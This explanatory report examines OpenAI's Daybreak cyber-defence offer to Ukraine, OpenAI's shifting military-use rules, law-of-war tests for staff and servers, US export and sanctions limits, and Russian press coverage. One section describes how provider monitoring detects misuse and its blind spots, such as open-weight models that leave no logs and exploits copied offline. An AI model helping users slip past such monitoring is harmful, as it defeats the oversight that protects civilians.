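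The IT Army's present position is less clear. *The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) describes a split in the group and discusses the HUR's ties to another Ukrainian group, the Cyber Corps. Neither the ministry nor OpenAI has suggested that volunteers will get Daybreak. The proposed Cyber Forces would be the most obvious official body to join for people who want to attack Russian networks.

This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the ministry would misuse Daybreak. Fedorov launched the IT Army in the first days of the invasion, when many people expected Kyiv to fall, and he no longer runs the ministry. Most of the group's attacks flooded targets with traffic, which doesn't require a software flaw, so Daybreak would have added little to them. The episode does show that the ministry once organised attacks itself and could do so within days.

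### What checks can catch and what outsiders can see

OpenAI can answer this doubt by pointing out that it verifies users, records their requests, and limits the offer to a civilian purpose. These safeguards work best against careless or obvious misuse. If a user at a Ukrainian water company asked a model to break into a computer system in Moscow, the request would stand out, and OpenAI could close the account. If Ukraine has only Blue, the models should also refuse much of the work of turning a software flaw into a working attack, because OpenAI keeps most of its usual safeguards for that tier.

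Investigators can also examine the pattern of requests. In a report on a Korean-language malware operation, OpenAI wrote that many requests fell into a "gray zone of dual-use activity". The users had asked for help with ordinary programming tasks, such as browser extensions and cryptocurrency transfers, and the requests looked suspicious only in combination. OpenAI disabled the accounts. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to Nimmo (2025). These cases show that OpenAI does look for misuse, but acting against a criminal or a hostile state is much easier than suspending a friendly government's access during a war.

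Anthropic has had a similar problem with the Russian side. According to 何's summary of a BBC report, Anthropic said Russian developers may have used Claude to make software for "kamikaze" drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Such use is hard to confirm because an AI company can see what a user asks for but often can't tell who the user is or where the finished code ends up. The same software for steering a drone round a tree can be used to deliver medicine or attack a trench.

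Russians can use an American company's general-purpose model against Ukraine, just as Ukrainians could use a defensive model to attack Russia. Writing drone software doesn't require access to Daybreak, so vetting the users of cyber tools does not prevent it. Ilves and Rogers also report that Russian hacks using AI are increasing. Refusing to help Ukrainian defenders would not keep AI out of the war, but it might leave Ukraine with less access to it.

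A Ukrainian unit that wanted to attack a Russian factory could run an open-weight model on its own computers and leave no records with an American company. Attackers are therefore less likely to use Daybreak, though a restricted model that was clearly better would still tempt them.

Outsiders can check only part of this. They can read Daybreak's general rules, see which models each tier includes, and search public vulnerability catalogues for flaws that Ukrainian teams have reported, which would be good evidence of defensive work. They can't see users' requests, Ukraine's terms or the flaws that a team decided to keep. An independent auditor with access to a sample of the records could check whether teams worked only on their own systems and reported the flaws they found to vendors, but would miss an exploit that someone had copied to a memory stick and taken away.

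### OpenAI's changing rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed those words without announcing it, but still banned developing or using weapons. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and gave cybersecurity tools with DARPA as an example, which made cyber defence one of the first reasons the company gave for working with the military.

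Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, told the outlet that under a rule that mentioned only weapons, a company could support command and control systems and still claim to have nothing to do with weapons. She thought such a claim would be disingenuous. Her objection applies to a system like Delta.

In December 2024 OpenAI then agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve its defences against drones. In 2025 it won its first direct Pentagon contract, worth $200 million, for work that included healthcare, data analysis and "proactive cyber defense", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Defense Department deal targets healthcare, data analysis, and cyber defense*. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon described the purpose more broadly, referring to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes another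 contract, worth $3.5 million, with the command that carries out American military cyber operations.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT available for "all lawful uses", and that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept that. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that officials on both sides said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

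An agreement on classified systems came later that month. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, says the department may not use the technology for mass surveillance at home, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's wording on weapons is narrower, forbidding the AI to direct them independently only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

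OpenAI says it can verify that the military keeps to these limits, because the models run in the cloud behind its own filters and some of its staff have security clearance. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof. Both can be right, since OpenAI's cleared engineers may be satisfied by a check that no one else can see. Ukrainians have the same difficulty with Daybreak.

In July 2026 OpenAI published general principles for such work, which cover its Pentagon contracts as well as later partnerships (*Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). The principles do not rule out offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" is the wrong place to draw the line, because the same operation can look like either, depending on its purpose and context. It asks instead whether people exercise real judgement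 over the use of force, whether the use is lawful, and whether somebody with authority can oversee it.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They still ban weapons work and breaking into other people's systems, and they require OpenAI's approval for any national security use. But the company can grant partners exceptions, case by case and on written terms. In less than three years, OpenAI has gone from banning all military use to being able to approve it for a particular government. Helping Ukraine attack Russian networks would need such an approval, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI has given one.

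### "Quite conditional"

Ben Crampton's remark in the prank call, that the line between offence and defence can be "quite conditional", matched company policy, set out in principles that have been public since July. Wilkins, however, presented the remark as an attempt to smooth over executives' doubts about military AI.

He was also partly right. The engineers with the faulty controller do the same work whether the result is a patch or a weapon, and a team that disables an attacking server may sincerely see it as defence. But other cases are clear. A hospital that scans its own code is defending itself, and an officer who uses an exploit to black out a Russian city is attacking, whatever the wider purpose of the war.

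The remark is more worrying when applied to cyber tools than to military operations in general. Daybreak's clearest rule is that the system's owner must agree, and it works because it doesn't depend on how good the user's reasons are. If OpenAI let a Ukrainian team set the rule aside for a worthy purpose, every team would claim to have one, and OpenAI would have to judge each claim during a war.

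OpenAI could still decide openly to support Ukrainian attacks on military targets. If it did, a separate agreement with different accounts and staff would be better, so that civilian teams would not lose access to Daybreak in a dispute over an attack.

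## Civilian help and military help under the law of war

When a company helps one side in a war, the law of war governs what the other side may do in response. OpenAI's help raises three separate questions: whether it makes the United States a party to the war, whether the company's staff lose their protection as civilians, and whether Russia may attack its property. Each question has its own legal test, and calling the help "civilian" doesn't answer any of them. For example, an engineer could lose protection even if her country stayed out of the war, and a server could become a lawful target even if nobody who worked on it did.

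### Does the United States become a party?

An international armed conflict begins when one state uses armed force against another. Most lawyers agree that supplying equipment, or even weapons, to a country at war does not by itself make the supplier's country a party to the conflict. The United States has openly sent Ukraine large amounts of weaponry since 2022, so a private company's offer of security software hardly changes the country's legal position.

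A state is responsible for what a private group does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers disagree about how much control this takes, as Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy. Lawyers agree, however, that financing or equipping a hacker group isn't enough. When the White House approved the first users of GPT-5.6 one by one, it controlled who got the model but not what they did with it. If US Cyber Command told OpenAI's engineers which Russian server to disable, the United States would be responsible for the attack.

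Neutrality law is a separate set of rules, also addressed to states, on how countries outside a war must treat the two sides. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war does not require a neutral government to stop private companies from selling arms to either side. Because neutrality law applies to states, OpenAI has no duty of neutrality that it would break by helping Ukraine and turning Russia away.

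The US government does have such duties, and it is harder to show that it has met them. Under the same convention, a neutral state's restrictions on private arms exports must apply equally to both sides, yet Washington blocks many exports to Russia that it allows to Ukraine. It can defend this with the doctrine of "qualified neutrality", which lets states favour the victim of an illegal war. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to condemn Russia's aggression. Critics of the doctrine reply that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, can release states from their duty to be impartial. Even if the critics are right, a breach of neutrality would not automatically make the United States a party to the war.

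The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is an unofficial study of international law in cyberspace by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre. One of its rules, which fits AI services better, bars a neutral state from knowingly letting a warring side use computers on its territory to carry out acts of war. If a Ukrainian unit used a model on an American server to hack a Russian command post, and the US government knew, Russia could accuse the United States of breaking this rule. Russia could not reasonably make that accusation if a Ukrainian team used the same server to find flaws in a hospital's code.

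### When company staff lose protection

Civilians may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. No treaty defines "direct part". In 2009 the ICRC proposed three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or objects that the law protects.
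- **Direct causation:** the harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A criminal who shuts down a Russian army supplier's computers for ransom may do a lot of harm, but his act fails the third condition because it is designed to make money, not to support Ukraine against Russia. The police can arrest him, but soldiers may not target him.

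Making weapons does not generally count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues apply this to people who develop and sell cyber tools, and to those who find unknown flaws, even if they pass the flaws to an army. An OpenAI researcher who trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in San Francisco would therefore keep her civilian protection even if a Ukrainian officer later misused the model. The cybersecurity newsletter Pwnallthethings argues that people don't become participants by accident through ordinary work at an American security company, even one helping Ukraine.

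Staff are at greater risk if they defend a network themselves. Expelling Russian military hackers from a system can count as direct participation in hostilities because it harms the hackers' operation. Greipl and colleagues say that sharing threat information to protect a civilian system would not count, but sharing it to protect a military one might.

Lawyers disagree about each part of this test. Some of the experts whom Greipl and colleagues consulted worried that almost any cyber activity could count as "adversely affecting" an army, and asked whether the threshold needed to be clearer. An older dispute concerns civilians who take part repeatedly. The ICRC says that they regain protection between acts. Its critics reply that this lets civilians keep returning to the fight while being protected in between, and that they should remain lawful targets until they stop for good.

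AI agents make it harder to tell when a civilian is taking part in hostilities. Suppose a company engineer starts an agent at six in the evening, and it spends the night removing Russian intruders from an army network while she sleeps. On one view, she stops taking part when her active role ends, so she is protected from attack again once she logs off. Many experts would instead look at how long she controls the operation's launch or effects. If she can stop the agent from her phone at any time, she arguably remains in control all night. A company could reduce this risk by handing control of the agent to Ukrainian soldiers.

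Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack. This loss is not a punishment, and taking part is not in itself a war crime. But civilians lack the immunity that protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If Russia captured an engineer who had defended a Ukrainian command system, it could try her under its own criminal law. When it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part, both sides must presume that they are not.

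### When property becomes a lawful target

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or in part, must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Any other object is civilian, and neither side may attack it. The protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not ratified it but uses much the same definition.

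Armies have to apply this test to particular objects, such as a server or a building, so OpenAI as a company can't be a military objective. The Tallinn Manual concludes that one router's military use does not make the whole network a target. An article in Lawfare explains that routers, modems and fibre-optic cables can qualify when used by warring sides or companies that support them.

The second part of the definition may protect much of a cloud service. If Russia destroyed one server and the company immediately moved that server's work to another, Russia would gain little. The protection is weaker where a service has no spare capacity or keeps an essential system in one place.

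Even if a server in Texas met both parts of the test in Article 52(2), the UN Charter would forbid Russia to attack it unless the Security Council authorised force or Russia was acting in self-defence. A missile strike on an American data centre would also start a second war. Article 52(2) therefore matters most for equipment in Ukraine, and OpenAI would have more reason to worry about it if the company installed machines in Kyiv.

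Lawyers also disagree about what else belongs in the definition:

- The Tallinn experts thought that a factory making software under contract to the enemy's armed forces was a military objective. A more cautious reading would ask what the software does, since an army also needs programs to run its hospitals.
- The United States includes some objects that merely sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it. The ICRC and many other governments require a closer link to the fighting.
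- Most of the Tallinn experts did not regard data as an "object". On that view, deleting a city's tax records might not break the ban on attacking civilian objects if no equipment stopped working. The ICRC considers that this would leave a serious gap in protection.

Companies can make mistakes less likely by separating civilian customers' systems from military ones. Greipl and colleagues recommend this where feasible, but note that it can be expensive and is sometimes technically impossible. A company that hosts a hospital's systems and an army unit's on the same machine may struggle to move either once fighting has started.

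### Hospital, power grid and command network

The table applies both tests to three kinds of help.

| Help | Could the supplier's staff lose protection? | Could the property be a lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching hospital software | No, if the work only protects medical care | No, unless someone misuses the hospital for military purposes |
| Securing a power grid that serves homes and bases | Unlikely for routine patching; possible during live defence of a part that supplies a base | Some parts, depending on their military use |
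| Securing a military command network | Unlikely for supplying a tool; quite likely for live defence | The network, yes; the supplier's equipment only if it meets both parts of the definition |

The hospital is the easiest case. The law gives medical facilities special protection beyond that of other civilian buildings, and the ICRC has warned about cyber operations against them for years, including in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). An engineer who fixes a hospital's booking system does no harm to a Russian military operation. If she blocks an attack on the hospital, she is defending others against an unlawful act. The hospital could lose its protection if, for example, someone used it to direct artillery, but normally only after a warning had been ignored.

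Lawfare notes that a technology company's support for an army's medical services would not turn the company's property into a military objective. Some help to an army is therefore legally safer than some help to a power company, so a supplier can't judge the risk only by whether its customer is military.

The power grid is harder to classify because it supplies both civilians and the military. A substation that supplies only a housing estate does not make an effective contribution to military action, but one that supplies an air base may. Even if that makes it a lawful target, Russia may not attack it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

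In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over strikes on Ukraine's power system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects. They added that the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive even where an installation might have been a military objective. The warrants are not convictions, and they concern missile strikes, but the same limits apply to a cyberattack that cuts off a city's heating in winter.

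An engineer who patches the grid's software months before an attack is several steps away from any harm to Russian forces, so her work would almost certainly fail the direct causation test. If she expels Russian hackers from the air base's substation during an attack, her work comes much closer to meeting it. But she may not know whether the intruders are soldiers or criminals, or even that the substation supplies a base. Greipl and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether such work has the required belligerent nexus.

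A command network such as Delta is a military objective because troops use it to fight. A supplier's employee who keeps it running during a Russian attack would probably meet all three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. Supplying software that Ukrainian soldiers use to protect the network is more like making a weapon. Daybreak mostly involves this kind of supply, since its customers run the models themselves, but an OpenAI engineer sent to help them during an attack could be participating directly.

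The people most at risk are the Ukrainians who use the tools, because they live within range of Russian missiles. Most are civilians, but some analysts at CERT-UA may be combatants, because it belongs to the State Service, which employs both military personnel and civilians. Russia could lawfully attack combatants whatever they are working on. An engineer at a water company does not become a combatant by opening a Daybreak account.

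### What the Red Cross asks of companies

The law of war binds companies' employees when they act in connection with a war, and it requires states to try to prevent violations by people under their authority. It generally places no duties on companies themselves. The ICRC has nevertheless advised technology companies to monitor how warring sides use their products, including security tools and cloud storage, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*.

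An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, recommends audits of whether any employees or property might lose protection. It also suggests that companies tell both sides, or the public, that they don't intend to take part in the fighting. OpenAI partly did this by announcing its help to Ukraine as "civilian defense". Its officials then made that message less convincing by discussing military needs with a man they believed to be Umerov, although discussing future help falls well short of direct participation.

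Such a company could also explain publicly which hospitals or emergency services would suffer if someone attacked its equipment. The attacking side would then have to take this into account. Naming Ukrainian hospitals that use Daybreak might attract hackers, so OpenAI would do better to name only the types of service.

### US export rules and occupied territory

American law also affects what OpenAI can supply. Since March 2022 the Commerce Department has controlled exports of certain tools for creating, delivering or commanding "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The rules don't cover technical information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and a broad licence exception covers much legitimate security work. The exception is stricter for governments in certain groups of countries, but the department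 moved Ukraine out of those groups at the end of 2020.

The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Daybreak has nearly the same rule. If OpenAI learned that a Ukrainian agency planned to use a controlled tool against a Russian power station, it would have to consider both US export law and its own terms.

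These controls apply less clearly to a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. The department has generally not treated letting a foreign customer use software over the internet as an export. An exploit that the model writes and the customer downloads could count as one. The government can also intervene directly, as it did when it suspended access to two Anthropic models. To help with a military command system, OpenAI might need approval from the State Department, which controls assistance to foreigners in operating or maintaining military equipment.

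Sanctions restrict where people can use the tools. A presidential order of December 2014 banned Americans from supplying almost any goods, services or technology to Crimea. Another, issued three days before the full-scale invasion, did the same for the self-declared "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk. Both sets of sanctions allow some exceptions, including for medicine and basic online communication. The 2022 order let the Treasury add other regions but did not itself name Kherson or Zaporizhzhia, large parts of which Russia occupied soon afterwards.

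OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". The company can block internet addresses in occupied areas, but an address doesn't always show where a user is. In 2022 the occupation authorities in Kherson rerouted local internet traffic through Russian networks, which could make a Ukrainian user appear to be in Russia. A Russian officer could likewise appear to be in Ukraine by renting a server in Kyiv, so OpenAI also needs the identity checks it uses for Daybreak.

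Suppose engineers in Kyiv use Daybreak to find a flaw in software that a Ukrainian company once installed in both Kharkiv and occupied Luhansk. Protecting Kharkiv is straightforward, but sending the patch to Luhansk might require a US licence and would probably mean dealing with Russian administrators. The law of war protects a hospital in Luhansk just as it protects one in Kharkiv, but American sanctions may stop the Luhansk hospital from getting the same help to defend itself.

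### How Russia described the agreement

Russian state media first reported the agreement in fairly neutral terms. On 23 September, RIA Novosti quoted OpenAI's statement about civilian infrastructure and added that agencies in other European countries already used Daybreak (*OpenAI даст Киеву доступ к программе кибербезопасности Daybreak*, 2026). The Russian defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, used a similar tone in *Украина получит доступ к системе киберзащиты OpenAI на базе ИИ* (2026), but tagged the story "Kyiv regime".

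The private news site Lenta.ru also described the purpose accurately, naming health care, energy and telecommunications. But its article *OpenAI предоставит Киеву доступ к своей программе кибербезопасности* (2026) ended with an accusation from August by the Russian diplomat Rodion Miroshnik that Ukrainian forces were using AI to strike buses. Miroshnik was not talking about Daybreak, but a reader could easily have connected the two.

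ANNA News, a pro-Russian war-reporting outlet, went further in *OpenAI бесплатно вооружает Украину ИИ* (2026). The headline says that OpenAI is "arming" Ukraine free of charge and calls Daybreak a hacking tool, but the article's opening repeats OpenAI's account of civilian defence. DonPress, which appears to be a pro-Ukrainian site, also used a dramatic headline in *Создатель ChatGPT включился в войну с рф на стороне Украины* (2026), saying that ChatGPT's creator had joined the war on Ukraine's side.

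Neither headline is a legal finding. None of the three questions depends on whether a company is "arming" Ukraine, and even a private company that sold Ukraine rifles would not, by doing so, make its country a party to the war or its office workers lawful targets. Giving someone access to a tool also falls short of direct participation, although "joining the war" sounds closer to it.

State media put more emphasis on military help after the prank call. On 18 November Вести.ru, citing the pranksters, reported that OpenAI intended to expand "military cooperation" with Ukraine. The same outlet's earlier article on the conversation, *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус выяснили, какую помощь OpenAI готовит Украине* (2026), listed better Ukrainian-language models and joint work on medical technology as well as contacts with the defence ministry.

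Life.ru's headline mentioned "hacking tests", but the words that the pranksters attributed to Crampton described "more aggressive" tests of a customer's own systems, not attacks on Russia. Life.ru also acknowledged that OpenAI had officially confirmed only the protection of civilian sites.

None of these reports quotes a Russian official threatening OpenAI over the agreement or commenting on it, though an official may have done so elsewhere. Two days before the announcement, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused Microsoft, Google and Meta, but not OpenAI, of supporting telephone fraudsters in Ukraine, according to Москва 24's *Захарова: Microsoft, Google и Meta поддерживали телефонных мошенников на Украине* (2026).

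Russia has made a more explicit threat against other companies. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, told a UN committee that commercial satellites supporting Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. That was Russia's position, and each satellite would still have to meet both parts of Article 52(2) to be a lawful target. For OpenAI, Russian hackers are a more immediate danger than a missile strike, and they are unlikely to consider whether an attack is legal or to give warning of it.
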